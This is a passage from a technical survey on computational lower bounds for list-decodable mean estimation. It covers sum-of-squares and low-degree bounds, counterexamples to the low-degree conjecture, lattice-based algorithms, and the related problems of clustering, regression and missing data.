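The proof constructs the assignment by pseudo-calibration, a technique from a 2016 paper on the planted clique problem. It assigns each monomial in v, such as v₁v₂, a low-degree polynomial in the data. For every low-degree test, the average product of this polynomial and the test on clean data must equal the average product of the true monomial and the test on data with a hidden direction. Low-degree tests therefore measure the same relationship between the data and the assigned numbers as they would between the data and a real v.

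For the constant monomial 1, this recipe gives the low-degree part of the likelihood ratio. The value assigned to this monomial can be close to 1 only if the low-degree advantage is small. A sum-of-squares bound obtained this way therefore includes a low-degree bound and, through the equivalence, a statistical-query bound.

Each data point enters the formulas through a Hermite coefficient of A. The coefficients of degree 1 to k vanish, so the construction restricted to terms of total degree at most k does not depend on the data. It assigns 1/d to v₁² and 0 to v₁v₂, the averages for a uniformly random sign pattern. The corresponding matrix is diagonal and has no negative eigenvalues. The difficulty comes from higher-degree terms, which depend on the data and could create negative eigenvalues.

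The proof writes the full matrix as LQLᵀ plus a small error, so it is enough to show that Q is sufficiently positive. In earlier proofs of this kind, a matrix independent of the data dominated Q, but in the hidden-direction problem a family of data-dependent matrices has comparable size. The proof represents the multiplication rules of the main family by matrices with at most D + 1 rows, where positivity reduces to identities for products of Hermite polynomials. It then extends the result to the remaining large terms and bounds the errors.

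### What the theorem gives for list decoding

The list-decoding version compares N(0, I) with a mixture αN(μ, I) + (1 − α)B, where μ has length at least of order α^(−1/k) and the bad distribution B may depend on μ. For fixed α and k and any ε between 0 and 1, the program fails to distinguish them with fewer than

d^((k+1)(1 − ε)/2)

samples, as long as its degree D grows more slowly than √(ε log d/log log d). The sample threshold is nearly sharp for the hidden-direction problem. If the moment of order k + 1 differs noticeably from the Gaussian one, a spectral algorithm succeeds with on the order of d^((k+1)/2) samples. An earlier sum-of-squares bound for the fair coin with values ±1, which matches three moments, reached only d^(3/2) samples, whereas this formula gives d² for three matched moments.

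The main theorem also applies to error of the optimal order. For a fixed small α, the explicit construction on a wider interval matches a number of moments proportional to log(1/α) and meets the theorem's other conditions, so the program needs d^(Ω(log(1/α))) samples as d grows.

To keep A away from discrete distributions, one of those conditions requires that no low-degree polynomial have a far smaller mean square under A than under N(0, 1). The uniform distribution on ±1 violates this, because x² − 1 is zero at both points but has mean square 2 under N(0, 1). In list decoding, the good points are spread like a Gaussian along v, so the condition holds for fixed α.

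The bound applies only to degrees that are o(√(log d/log log d)). With logarithms to base two, √(log d/log log d) is 1.7 at d = 1,000 and only 6.3 at d = 10¹⁰⁰. The bound therefore rules out every fixed degree as d tends to infinity, and hence polynomial-size programs of this form, but it is far from ruling out exponential-size ones. The low-degree theorem, by contrast, covers degrees up to a power of d.

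The constants in the proof are also so large that, for D = 2, the theorem's conditions as stated hold only when d is greater than 10^100,000. The theorem is best read as a statement about growth rates, since it guarantees nothing for datasets of realistic size.

Several sum-of-squares algorithms for robust estimation use a program with an extra unknown for every data point, which indicates whether the point is genuine. The program in the lower bound has no such unknowns. *Sum-of-squares lower bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* predicts that adding these unknowns would give the program little more power, since low-degree polynomials often approximate them, but its theorem does not prove this.

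Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026) used the general hidden-direction theorems to add low-degree and threshold-test bounds to a statistical-query bound for Gaussian data with missing points. The table compares the results for an A that matches k moments, leaving out constant factors. In each row, c or ε is a small constant.

| Model | Number of samples below which it fails | Limit on the algorithm | What remains open |
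|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical queries | d^(k/2), converting tolerance τ to 1/τ² samples | Fewer than exponentially many queries | Algorithms that use individual points |
| Low-degree advantage | d^((k+1)(1/2 − c))/χ² | At most d^(c/4) points combined in one term | Polynomials that work despite a small advantage |
| Polynomial threshold tests | d^(k(1/4 − c)) | Degree below a small power of d | Whether the exponent is nearer k/2 when χ² is bounded |
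| Sum-of-squares | d^((k+1)(1 − ε)/2) | Degree growing more slowly than √(ε log d/log log d) | Higher degrees, and programs with an unknown for each point |

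## How far lower bounds for restricted algorithms can be trusted

The case against an efficient algorithm for list-decodable mean estimation comes down to a short argument:

1. Statistical-query algorithms, low-degree tests and sum-of-squares programs all need resources of order d^(Ω(log(1/α))) on the hard instance at the optimal error.
2. If a problem of this kind has an efficient algorithm, one of those classes contains an algorithm that does about as well.
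3. Therefore no efficient algorithm reaches the optimal error.

The first premise is a set of theorems with limits on degree and dimension, and the second is a generalisation from experience. Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021) observe in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* that the best known polynomial-time algorithms for a surprisingly wide range of statistical problems belong to these classes, and that researchers have used the classes to predict where new problems become hard.

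The oldest exception is the problem of finding unknown bits from equations that each give the parity of a random subset of them. All three classes fail on it, but Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for linear equations, solves it quickly. Elimination only works if the equations are correct, and if 5% of the answers are wrong, a set of 1,000 equations is entirely correct with probability about 5 × 10⁻²³. Many researchers therefore treated elimination as a special case and restricted the second premise to problems with noise.

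### Lattice reduction and exact data

If A, the distribution along the hidden direction v, takes only the values +1 and −1, low-degree tests need on the order of d² samples. In 2021 two groups independently found polynomial-time algorithms that need far fewer. The method of Zadik and colleagues uses d + 1 samples, which for d = 1,000 is 1,001 instead of about a million. They also prove that d − 1 samples are too few to determine v exactly. The algorithm of Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, uses 2d samples and also works for many other discrete distributions.

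Any 1,001 points in 1,000 dimensions satisfy a linear relation c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … = 0, and the coefficients are easy to compute from the data. Projecting this relation onto the unknown direction v gives c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … = 0, where each tᵢ = v·xᵢ is +1 or −1. The task is now to find 1,001 signs that make a known weighted sum equal zero. There are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ sign patterns, and if the coefficients are of size about one, the wrong pattern that comes closest to zero typically misses it by about 10⁻³⁰⁰. With enough digits of precision, only the true signs and their reversal give zero. Solving the linear equations v·xᵢ = tᵢ then gives v, up to its sign.

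Trying all the patterns would take forever. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm of 1982 avoids this by working with a lattice, the set of all whole-number combinations of some fixed vectors. It finds a lattice vector that is at most exponentially longer than the shortest one. For the hidden-direction problem, one builds a lattice in which a list of integers t₁, t₂, … has squared length

t₁² + t₂² + … + W·(c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + …)²,

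where W is an enormous weight. The true signs make the last term vanish, so their vector has length about 32. Unrelated vectors are so much longer that even an exponentially inaccurate search cannot confuse them with it. To make this work, Zadik and colleagues keep more than d⁴ binary digits of each coefficient, which is over a trillion digits for d = 1,000.

The LLL method's advantage over the restricted classes grows when A is a discrete distribution that matches more moments. If A matches k moments, statistical-query algorithms need a tolerance of d^(−Ω(k)), by a 2024 theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues that also covers discrete distributions. The LLL method still needs only 2d samples. It is not surprising that one algorithm can beat all three lower bounds, since they all rest on moment matching.

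The method fails if the data contain even small errors. If the coordinates along v are off by ε, the true signs give a weighted sum of roughly ε instead of zero. With d + 1 samples, some wrong list of integers then gives a sum closer to zero unless ε is below about 2 to the power −Cd² for some constant C. Diakonikolas and Kane draw 2d samples because these satisfy d linear relations, and a wrong list is much less likely to satisfy all of them by accident. This raises the tolerance to about 2 to the power −Cd, which is still far smaller than the error in measured data. At d = 1,000 the method needs hundreds of digits, while ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about 16.

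These data contain plenty of Gaussian noise, as Zadik and colleagues point out, but none of it lies along v. Hopkins's low-degree conjecture requires noise that does not depend on the signal. For Gaussian data, the appropriate noise replaces each point x with √(1 − δ²)·x + δz, where z is a fresh standard Gaussian point. This noise blurs the two values of A and makes LLL fail, so the algorithm does not contradict the conjecture.

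Applying the same noise to the hard instance for list decoding changes it very little. The good points follow N(mv, I) before the noise and N(√(1 − δ²)·mv, I) afterwards. Their covariance is unchanged, and with δ = 0.1 their mean shrinks by 0.5%. The noise multiplies each Hermite coefficient of the pool by a constant, so coefficients that were zero remain zero and the first k moments still match. The result is another list-decoding instance with slightly different bad points, so a correct list-decoding algorithm must be able to tolerate this noise.

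An adversary could choose the bad points carelessly. In the extreme case for k = 2, with α = 0.01, every bad point has coordinate −0.1 along v, so all the bad points lie in one hyperplane. For d = 1,000, a random set of 1,000 points contains only bad ones with probability about 4 × 10⁻⁵. After tens of thousands of attempts, one such set would reveal the hyperplane, and the other bad points would confirm it. The explicit construction avoids this weakness because its bad points have a bounded density. The proportion of its points within 10⁻³⁰⁰ of a whole number along v is on the order of 10⁻³⁰⁰, so LLL has no exact values to find.

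In this respect, the evidence is better for list decoding than for planted clique. Zadik and colleagues note that replacing even a small constant fraction of a network's links at random would destroy a planted clique. The conjecture therefore covers only a noisy version of planted clique, in which the hidden group is unusually dense.

### Error-correcting codes and the low-degree conjecture

Noise tolerance would settle the matter if the low-degree conjecture were true, but it is false, even in its original setting.

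In that setting, the input is a graph on N vertices. Under the null hypothesis, a fair coin decides each edge. The planted distribution can have any structure as long as relabelling the vertices leaves it unchanged, and noise then replaces each edge by a new coin flip with some fixed probability. The conjecture says that if the advantage is bounded before the noise is added, for degrees slightly above log N, then no polynomial-time test succeeds afterwards. Many later papers used a more ambitious version, in which a bounded advantage up to degree D rules out algorithms faster than N^D, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

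Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) refuted the ambitious version in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, using Reed–Solomon codes. Such a code turns a message into a polynomial over a finite number system and records the polynomial's values at many points. If the polynomial is random and has degree below t, any t of its values are independent and uniformly random, so a test that combines at most t values can't distinguish them from random noise. But a long list of values is redundant enough that decoding algorithms from the late 1990s can recover a short list of candidate polynomials even when most of the values are wrong.

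In the planted graph, a hidden set of about log N vertices carries the code. Each other vertex's edges to this set encode a point and the polynomial's value there. Noise corrupts many of these records. If each record used 20 bits and the noise flipped 5% of the bits, about 36% of the records would survive intact, and this share falls as the graph grows. The list decoder can tolerate this, but it requires the code-carrying vertices in the correct order, so the algorithm tries every possibility. For ten vertices out of 1,000, there are about 10³⁰ ordered choices.

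The total running time is N^(O(log N)), which is quasi-polynomial. When the noise rate is small, the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to a degree close to N, so the ambitious conjecture implied a nearly exponential running time. Buhai and colleagues also gave a polynomial-time version for rectangular inputs, but these fall outside Hopkins's original symmetry condition, so the original conjecture about polynomial time was not refuted until a year later.

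*The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, a July 2026 preprint by Mao, refutes that conjecture by constructing a graph in which each vertex has a hidden string of bits and each edge depends on the strings at its two ends. The edges between a fixed vertex and all the others are then values of one low-degree polynomial over the two-element field. A product of a few such polynomials also has fairly low degree, so all the products lie in a space of limited dimension.

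The test uses this limit. It takes the edges between a small group of vertices and a larger one, multiplies them in small sets, and arranges the products in a matrix with one column for each vertex in the larger group. For a random graph, the columns are almost certainly linearly independent. For the planted graph, the columns lie in a space with fewer dimensions than there are columns, so they must be dependent. A small constant rate of noise leaves enough columns unchanged to preserve the dependence. Computing the rank takes time proportional to N², the size of the input, even though any set of up to order (log N)^(r−1) edges looks perfectly random, where r is any fixed whole number of at least 3.

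Sum-of-squares bounds have similar exceptions. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (Błasiok, Lou and colleagues, 2026) studies equations that each give the parity of a few unknown bits, with a third of the answers flipped at random. When the equations overlap little enough, existing theorems show that both low-degree polynomials and sum-of-squares programs fail. The paper constructs systems with this property that are also Reed–Muller codes, and a decoder solves them in time polynomial in the number of equations. The systems do not satisfy the symmetry condition of the low-degree conjecture, but the algorithm cannot be dismissed as brittle, because it tolerates heavy noise.

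These results remove the most general support for the second premise. Mao also extends the counterexample to data that are standard Gaussian under the null hypothesis, with the kind of noise that defeats LLL. So although the list-decoding instance survives that noise, it may not be hard. Mao concludes that a valid general conjecture would need a further condition.

Mao cites a theorem by Hsieh and colleagues for distributions that stay the same under every rearrangement of the input's entries. If low-degree tests fail up to a high enough degree on such a distribution, then every test, however slow, fails once noise is added. Hidden-direction data are less symmetric, because shuffling coordinates between data points would destroy the direction.

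In the counterexamples, researchers chose the planted distribution so that a decoder would succeed, whereas in list decoding an adversary chooses the bad data to make every algorithm fail. Once v is fixed, the points of the hard instance are independent draws from a smooth distribution, and the construction contains nothing that acts as a codeword with redundant values. No known decoder applies to this instance, but that does not prove that no decoder could work.

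Researchers still used the low-degree method after the first refutation. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (April 2026) reports that the failure of logarithmic-degree polynomials is widely believed to be compelling evidence against polynomial-time algorithms, but it presents its own lower bounds as conditional evidence. The bounds for list decoding can reasonably be read the same way, though Mao's result has since made the condition harder to state.

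### A counterexample from robust statistics

Decoding algorithms for algebraic codes are unlikely tools for cleaning contaminated data. In *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery*, Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) found an exception to low-degree lower bounds that is much closer to list decoding and uses a far simpler algorithm.

In robust subspace recovery, a fraction α of the points lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace, and the rest are spread over the whole space. Jia and Vijayaraghavan consider the easiest cases, where the subspace is a line through the origin or just the origin. Under their null hypothesis, no such concentration exists. Each null point is a Gaussian draw multiplied by its own random scale, drawn from N(0, 1), so some points lie far from the origin and others very close to it.

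To find a hidden line, an algorithm can take a few times 1/α points and check whether any two lie on a common line through the origin, which null points almost never do. If the special points sit at the origin, the algorithm only needs to count the points there. For example, with d = 10,000 and α = 1%, the theorem for the origin case uses about 920 samples, of which about nine are at the origin. Counting them takes time proportional to the size of the dataset.

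The low-degree advantage nevertheless stays bounded up to degree of order √d/log d, which would normally suggest that even quasi-polynomial time is not enough. Averages of powers depend mostly on the points far from the origin, so a few extra points at the origin barely change them, and small adjustments elsewhere can hide the change. A polynomial needs high degree to be large only very near the origin. In the line case, the planted and null distributions have exactly the same moments up to an order that grows slowly with d.

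The algorithm also tolerates substantial noise. It still works if null samples replace any fixed fraction of the planted samples, short of all of them, or if an adversary moves every point, as long as each move is small compared with the point's length or below a fixed distance. No algorithm, however slow, can tolerate moves more than a constant factor larger. Jia and Vijayaraghavan's example does not formally contradict Hopkins's conjecture, because the coordinates of a null point share a random scale and so are not independent. But the problem is natural, and an analyst might well try this algorithm without knowing any theory.

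The trick depends heavily on that unusual null distribution. Suppose instead that the null data are N(0, I), as in the list-decoding test. With d = 10,000, nearly all null points have length close to 100, and the average of (|x|² − d)² is 20,000. Placing 1% of the points at the origin would add about a million to this average, so a degree-four polynomial would easily detect the change.

The list-decoding instance has no tight group to find. The good points have standard deviation one in every direction, so for d = 1,000 two of them are typically about 45 units apart, much like any other two points. The explicit construction keeps the density of the pool along v below 0.8, compared with a peak of 0.4 for a clean Gaussian, so a slab of width 0.01 perpendicular to v can contain at most 0.8% of the points.

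Even an exact concentration is hard to detect if it affects only one direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved a statistical-query lower bound for deciding whether a fraction α of otherwise Gaussian-looking data lies in an unknown hyperplane. In d dimensions, it takes d points to reveal a hyperplane through the origin, compared with two for a line through the origin. With α = 0.1 and d = 1,000, the probability that 1,000 random points all come from the hyperplane is around 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Jia and Vijayaraghavan draw a similar contrast with non-Gaussian component analysis, which they say is believed to be computationally hard.

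Still, their result is the most relevant warning for robust statistics because it shows that low-degree bounds can miss a simple, noise-tolerant algorithm that looks for a few unusually related points. Buhai and colleagues found a second natural exception, in which the largest eigenvalue distinguishes two random-matrix distributions but low-degree polynomials do not. The null distribution in this example also has dependent entries. The list-decoding problem lacks the specific features behind both examples, but each example weakens the assumption that the restricted classes contain every natural method.

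### Evidence from lattice cryptography

A reduction from a problem that cryptographers already trust to be hard would not depend on the second premise. Researchers have found such reductions for instances closely related to the hard one.

The reductions start from learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding a secret vector of whole numbers from many linear equations that hold only approximately, modulo some number q. Gaussian elimination would solve the problem if the equations were exact. An efficient algorithm for LWE would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximately finding short vectors in any lattice, even the hardest ones. It would also threaten much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, which relies on LWE being hard.

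Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020) introduced a version of LWE with Gaussian data in *Continuous LWE*. Each point x has a label equal to γ(v·x) plus a small error, modulo 1. The number γ controls how quickly the label repeats as x moves along the secret direction v. Keeping only the points whose label is close to zero leaves thin, equally spaced layers perpendicular to v. These layers resemble the pancakes in the statistical-query bound for Gaussian mixtures, but because they are equally spaced, they match the Gaussian moments only approximately. The mismatch shrinks extremely fast as the layers get closer together.

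Bruna and colleagues prove that if γ is at least 2√d and the thickness of the layers shrinks no faster than a power of d, an efficient test for the layers would give an efficient quantum algorithm for worst-case lattice problems. Moderately blurred layers are therefore hard to find if lattice problems are hard. This is consistent with the success of LLL, which finds layers that are exact or exponentially thin. For ordinary LWE, *Near-Optimal Time-Sparsity Trade-Offs for Solving Noisy Linear Equations* (2024) similarly notes that LLL-type attacks succeed when q is exponentially larger than the errors, and that this limit is tight under standard lattice assumptions.

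*Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan, 2022) gives a direct reduction from ordinary LWE that does not need a quantum computer. Bruna and colleagues had shown that approximating the density of a mixture of about √d Gaussians is hard. The new reduction lowers the number of Gaussians to (log d)^(1+ε) for any fixed ε > 0, assuming that LWE takes nearly exponential time to solve. This assumption is stronger than the usual polynomial one, but consistent with the best known attacks. Under the polynomial assumption, the reduction still gives hardness for d^ε Gaussians.

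The 2017 statistical-query bound implied that learning a mixture of K Gaussians takes super-polynomial resources as soon as K grows with d. Under lattice assumptions, the results above confirm this for all algorithms, except when K grows more slowly than about log d. Bruna and colleagues also give a simple second-moment algorithm that runs in time about exp(γ²), which is polynomial when γ is of order √log d, and Gupte and colleagues prove hardness for γ only slightly larger than that. So if the lattice assumptions hold, simple moment calculations are close to the best that any efficient algorithm can do in this hidden-direction problem.

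Continuous LWE has also yielded bounds for learning from badly labelled data. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression* (2023) gives lower bounds for finding a nearly optimal linear classifier when the labels may not follow any linear rule, and these bounds nearly match the known algorithms. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) extends this work to classifiers whose boundary passes through the origin.

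No reduction from LWE, continuous LWE or another lattice problem to list-decodable mean estimation seems to have been published. The existing hard mixtures do not directly provide one, because their layers are thin along the secret direction v, with almost empty gaps between them. In list decoding, the good points have standard deviation one along v, so the pool's density must be at least α times that of a unit-variance Gaussian everywhere, including in the gaps. An algorithm could therefore solve every list-decoding instance and still fail on the layered mixtures, so their hardness does not imply that list decoding is hard. A useful reduction would have to hide v in a pool that contains a unit-variance Gaussian displaced by about √log(1/α).

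## Which assumptions create the gap and which remove it

The gap in list-decodable mean estimation depends on assuming that the good points come from a unit Gaussian and that the bad points can be anything. Efficient algorithms come close to the best possible result if the learner knows only that the good data have bounded variance, or if the bad data form well-separated clusters of the same shape as the good data. The gap is much wider for fitting a linear rule than for estimating a mean. It also remains when the adversary can delete genuine points but cannot add any.

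### Good data with bounded covariance

Suppose the learner knows only that the good distribution has variance at most 1 in every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues showed in their original list-decoding paper that the best possible error is then of order α^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors.

Suppose each coordinate of a point is independently 10 with probability 1% and 0 otherwise. For any coordinate i, the points whose i-th coordinate is 10 make up 1% of the data and have variance below 1 in every direction, so they could be the good data for α = 0.01. The means of any two such groups are 14 units apart. In 1,000 dimensions, a list that guarantees an error below 7 therefore needs 1,000 entries, regardless of the number of samples or the computing time.

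Efficient algorithms reach this limit. The polynomial-time method of Charikar and colleagues came within a logarithmic factor of it, and *List Decodable Mean Estimation in Nearly Linear Time* (Cherapanamjeri, Mohanty and Yau, 2020) removed that factor. The newer algorithm needs on the order of d/α samples and returns O(1/α) candidates. Its running time is close to the size of the dataset, multiplied by a polynomial in 1/α.

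A slow version of the method shows why variances are enough. It searches for a weighted group of points, with about an α-fraction of the data's total weight, whose largest variance in any direction is as small as possible. It adds the group's mean to the list, removes the group's weight from the data, and repeats until no data are left. Two groups with small variance share few points if their means are much more than α^(−1/2) apart. So if no mean on the list were close to μ, the groups would have used up hardly any of the good points, contradicting the fact that no data are left. Finding the best group exactly is hard, so the fast algorithm improves a group step by step. Whenever it gets stuck, a companion calculation finds many bad points to remove.

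This guarantee of error α^(−1/2) also holds when the good data are Gaussian. The Gaussian assumption makes a much smaller error possible, which a bound on the variances alone is not enough to achieve.

### Bad data that form round clusters

Suppose the data come from K Gaussian clusters, each with standard deviation one in every direction. List decoding with α = 1/K can separate them when their centres are only slightly further apart than the minimum, which is of order √log K, but it takes quasi-polynomial time. *Clustering Mixtures with Almost Optimal Separation in Polynomial Time* (Li and Liu, 2021) gives an algorithm that takes time polynomial in d and K and works at separation (log K)^(1/2 + c) for any fixed c > 0.

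Like earlier methods, this one uses high-order moments, but without writing them out in full. It uses polynomials chosen so that the Gaussian noise cancels when they are averaged. In one dimension, x² − 1 has average μ² under N(μ, 1), and x³ − 3x has average μ³. In d dimensions, the degree-t averages form a table of all products of t coordinates of μ. For a mixture of K clusters, they form a weighted sum of K such tables, one per cluster. Each table has d^t entries, but because there are only K tables, all the useful information lies in a K-dimensional space.

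Li and Liu apply this idea to differences between pairs of points. A difference has mean zero if both points come from the same cluster and a large mean otherwise. With ten clusters, there are 45 non-zero means, up to sign. The algorithm compresses the information at each degree to 45 numbers, multiplies these by the d coordinates to reach the next degree, and compresses again. For d = 1,000, it therefore works with a matrix of 45,000 rows at every degree, whereas a full table of degree six has 10¹⁸ entries. The final compressed values are small for pairs from the same cluster and large for all others.

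A second theorem covers clusters that are shifted copies of a non-Gaussian distribution, at separation (log K)^(1 + c), as long as the learner can draw samples from that distribution. The distribution must also meet a technical condition, and the largest separation can be at most polynomially larger than the smallest. In both theorems, the learner knows the shape of a cluster or can sample from it.

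No mixture of unit Gaussians can imitate the hard instance for list decoding. The variance of such a mixture along any line is 1 plus the variance of the centres, so displacing a cluster always increases it. In the hard instance, the bad points offset the variance added by the displaced good points because they are slightly less spread out than a unit Gaussian along the secret direction. With α = 0.01 and a displacement of 2.1, their variance in that direction must be about 0.95 to balance the second moment. Matching higher moments imposes further conditions.

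Li and Liu assume that every pair of clusters is well separated, so their result does not cover an adversary who places unit Gaussians close together. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (Diakonikolas and Iakovidis, 2025) allows each bad point to come from a unit Gaussian with its own arbitrary centre. Its polynomial-time algorithm estimates the true mean to any desired accuracy, but only if the bad points are a sufficiently small minority. If most points were bad, the adversary could again produce ten identical clouds, and no single estimate would be reliable.

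### Clusters of unknown width

The gap returns if the clusters can be narrower than a unit Gaussian and the learner does not know their covariance. *SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Mixtures of Separated and Bounded Covariance Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) studies K clusters of nearly equal size, with centres at least K^s apart for some exponent s. All clusters have the same covariance, with variance at most 1 in every direction. Statistical-query algorithms need either exponentially many queries or, under the usual conversion from tolerance to sample size, d^(Ω(1/s)) samples. Known algorithms run in time (dK)^(O(1/s)), so the exponents agree up to a constant factor. When the separation grows only like a power of log K, these bounds are quasi-polynomial.

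The proof needs a mixture that matches many Gaussian moments even though its centres are far apart. This is impossible along a single line, because a distribution that matches enough moments of N(0, 1) must put most of its mass near zero, where there is no room for several distant centres. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore place the centres in a hidden subspace of several dimensions. Random Gaussian points in m dimensions are typically at least √m apart, so a separation of Δ needs about Δ² dimensions. Matching t moments then imposes about Δ^(2t) conditions, and the mixture needs about that many centres to satisfy them. For Δ = K^(1/8), this allows about four matched moments. Linear programming duality shows that suitable weights for the random centres exist, and blurring each centre with a narrow Gaussian turns it into a cluster.

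If the learner knew the common covariance, it could rescale the data so that every cluster had unit variance. This would only push the centres further apart, and Li and Liu's algorithm would then apply. Not knowing the covariance therefore raises the complexity from polynomial to quasi-polynomial, at least for statistical-query algorithms.

A smaller gap appears at separations of order √K. At separation √K/3, with K much smaller than log d, statistical-query algorithms need about d^1.99 samples or exponentially many queries, although O(Kd) samples are enough in principle. When the separation is larger by a constant or logarithmic factor, an efficient algorithm succeeds with order Kd samples.

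### Linear regression

In list-decodable linear regression, each data point is an input x with a label y. For the good points, x follows N(0, I) and y equals β·x plus Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. The learner must return a list with at least one candidate close to β. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2021) prove that O(d/α³) samples are enough for an error of about σ/α with a list of length O(1/α). This error is the best possible, up to logarithmic factors, for lists of length polynomial in 1/α. The exponential-time search for a mean uses a sample of the same order.

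The computational cost is much higher. Suppose β has length at most 1, so that always answering zero gives an error of at most 1. To reach an error of 1/4 when σ is at most α, a statistical-query algorithm needs one of the following:

- a query of tolerance at most d^(−Ω(1/√α))/σ
- exponentially many queries
- an exponentially long list

For mean estimation, the exponent of d is of order log(1/α). At α = 0.0001, log(1/α) is about 9, while 1/√α is 100. The two sum-of-squares algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues compare need even larger samples, with exponents of order 1/α⁴. So there is strong evidence for a large gap, but its exact size is unknown.

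Regression is harder because the good data are easier to hide once the label is fixed. If β has length 1 and the label is y, the good inputs lie in a slab perpendicular to β, about σ thick and roughly y from the origin. The adversary can fill the space around this slab so that the inputs with that label look Gaussian. In the extreme case of label 0 and no noise, the slab is a hyperplane. A set of 155 points used in numerical integration puts just over 10% of its mass at zero and matches the first 309 moments of N(0, 1). An adversary could therefore match all 309 moments even with 10% of these inputs on the hyperplane. In mean estimation with α = 0.1, the adversary could match only three moments at a displacement of √ln(1/α).

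A full proof must blur the points in this construction to keep the chi-squared divergence finite, and must handle all labels at once. For large labels, the slab lies far from the origin, where a Gaussian has little mass, so bad points must make up nearly all the data with such labels. Diakonikolas and colleagues achieve this by giving the bad data a wider range of labels than the good data. Because few good points have large labels, the overall fraction of bad points stays within the limit. The resulting exponent, of order 1/√α, may be lower than the true one.

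The running time depends mainly on how scarce the good data are. *List-decodable Covariance Estimation* (Ivkov, 2022) gives a regression algorithm whose error is exponentially small in d, which is possible only when the labels have no noise. Its running time is polynomial in d for a fixed fraction α of good data, but the exponent is polynomial in 1/α.

As with clustering, regression becomes easier when the rest of the data have a known structure. If the data come from K equally common linear rules that differ enough from one another, an algorithm can learn all of them with complexity that grows only quasi-polynomially in K. List decoding with α = 1/K would also solve this problem, but Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that, by their lower bound, no statistical-query algorithm for list decoding can match that complexity.

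Information about which points belong together can also remove the obstacle. In *Efficient List-Decodable Regression using Batches*, Das, Jain and colleagues (2022) assume that the data arrive in batches, for example one from each contributor, and that an α-fraction of the batches are entirely genuine. If each batch contains slightly more than 1/α samples, a polynomial-time algorithm returns O(1/α²) candidates, one of which is close to β. The algorithm needs d/α² genuine batches, up to logarithmic factors. A batch can be far too small to determine β by itself. For example, with α = 0.01 and d = 10,000, a few hundred samples per batch might be enough, depending on the constants.

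Other changes make regression impossible for any algorithm. Suppose the d coordinates of x and the label y are all independent, and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. For every coordinate i, the linear rule y = xᵢ fits half of the data perfectly, and the inputs in that half are still uniformly random. An accurate list therefore needs d entries. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues cite general results of this kind for inputs whose tails are as light as a Gaussian's. Regression requires inputs that are also spread out in every direction.

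### An adversary who can only delete

Whether a value is missing often depends on the value itself. For example, people with depression are more likely to leave a questionnaire incomplete. In the model that Diakonikolas and colleagues study in their 2026 paper, every point is drawn from N(μ, I), but an adversary chooses the probability, from 0 to 1 − α, that each possible value goes missing. The learner sees a blank in place of each missing point. The paper calls this realizable ε-contamination, where ε = 1 − α, and writes δ for the error. The formulas below instead use ε for the error, as Chen and colleagues do in their high-accuracy results.

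With enough data, the learner can find μ to any accuracy, even when most points are missing, and it needs only a single answer. Deletions can lower the density at any location by a factor of at most 1/α. The densities of two Gaussians whose means are ε apart differ by more than this factor at distances beyond about log(1/α)/ε, so the tails distinguish them. For α = 0.1 and ε = 0.5, the relevant distance is 4.6, and about two Gaussian draws in a million land that far out on one side. In general, the number of samples needed is of order

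d/(αε²) + exp(Θ(log²(1/α)/ε²)).

The second term is large but does not depend on d. However, the known method for achieving this sample size in high dimensions checks exponentially many directions.

Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that efficient algorithms need far more data. Along a secret direction, their adversary deletes points so that the visible ones follow N(0, 1) exactly out to a distance of order log(1/α)/ε. A small polynomial correction near zero then repairs the moments, as in the list-decoding construction. The number of matched moments is roughly the square of that distance. Statistical-query algorithms therefore need exponentially many queries or a tolerance of about

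d^(−Ω(log²(1/α)/ε²)),

up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

The formal theorem is weaker than this formula when α is small. Its adversary always keeps slightly more than half of the points, so log(2/(1 + α)), which is always below 0.7, replaces log(1/α). At α = 0.01, the exponent is about 45 times smaller. This weakness probably comes from the construction. An adversary who keeps a fraction √α of the points can match the Gaussian out to about log(1/α)/(2ε), which should restore the dependence on α up to a constant factor. The paper does not prove this version.

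The paper's algorithm comes close to the bound. With k of order log²(1/α)/ε², it needs (kd)^(O(k)) samples, and its running time is polynomial in this number apart from a very large factor that does not depend on d. It first runs a list-decoding algorithm to get a list of candidates, then compares them in pairs to pick one. For each pair, it estimates the mean along the line through both candidates and eliminates the one further from the estimate. This works because the visible points are all genuine. The algorithm then uses moments up to order k to find a small subspace that contains nearly all of the remaining error, and searches that subspace exhaustively. Order k is enough because a shift by ε multiplies the k-th moment by at least exp(√k·ε/3), while deletions can reduce a moment by a factor of at most 1/α.

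Every instance of this problem is also a list-decoding instance with the same α. In an equivalent description of the model, each point is protected with probability α, and the adversary can blank out only the unprotected points. If the learner replaces the blanks with arbitrary points, an α-fraction of the dataset still consists of untouched draws from N(μ, I).

The lower bound should therefore also apply to high-accuracy list decoding, although this is an inference from the definitions, not a theorem in the paper. A fast list-decoding algorithm with error ε would produce candidates for the missing-data problem, and pairwise comparisons could pick out a good one. These comparisons are one-dimensional, so the number of samples they need hardly depends on d. For fixed α, this lower bound nearly matches the upper bound from Chen and colleagues' algorithm, whose exponent is also of order log²(1/α)/ε².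 The moment-matching argument for list decoding already gave the same exponent, but it used an adversary who could invent data. The computational difficulty therefore does not depend on false data or on the need for a list.

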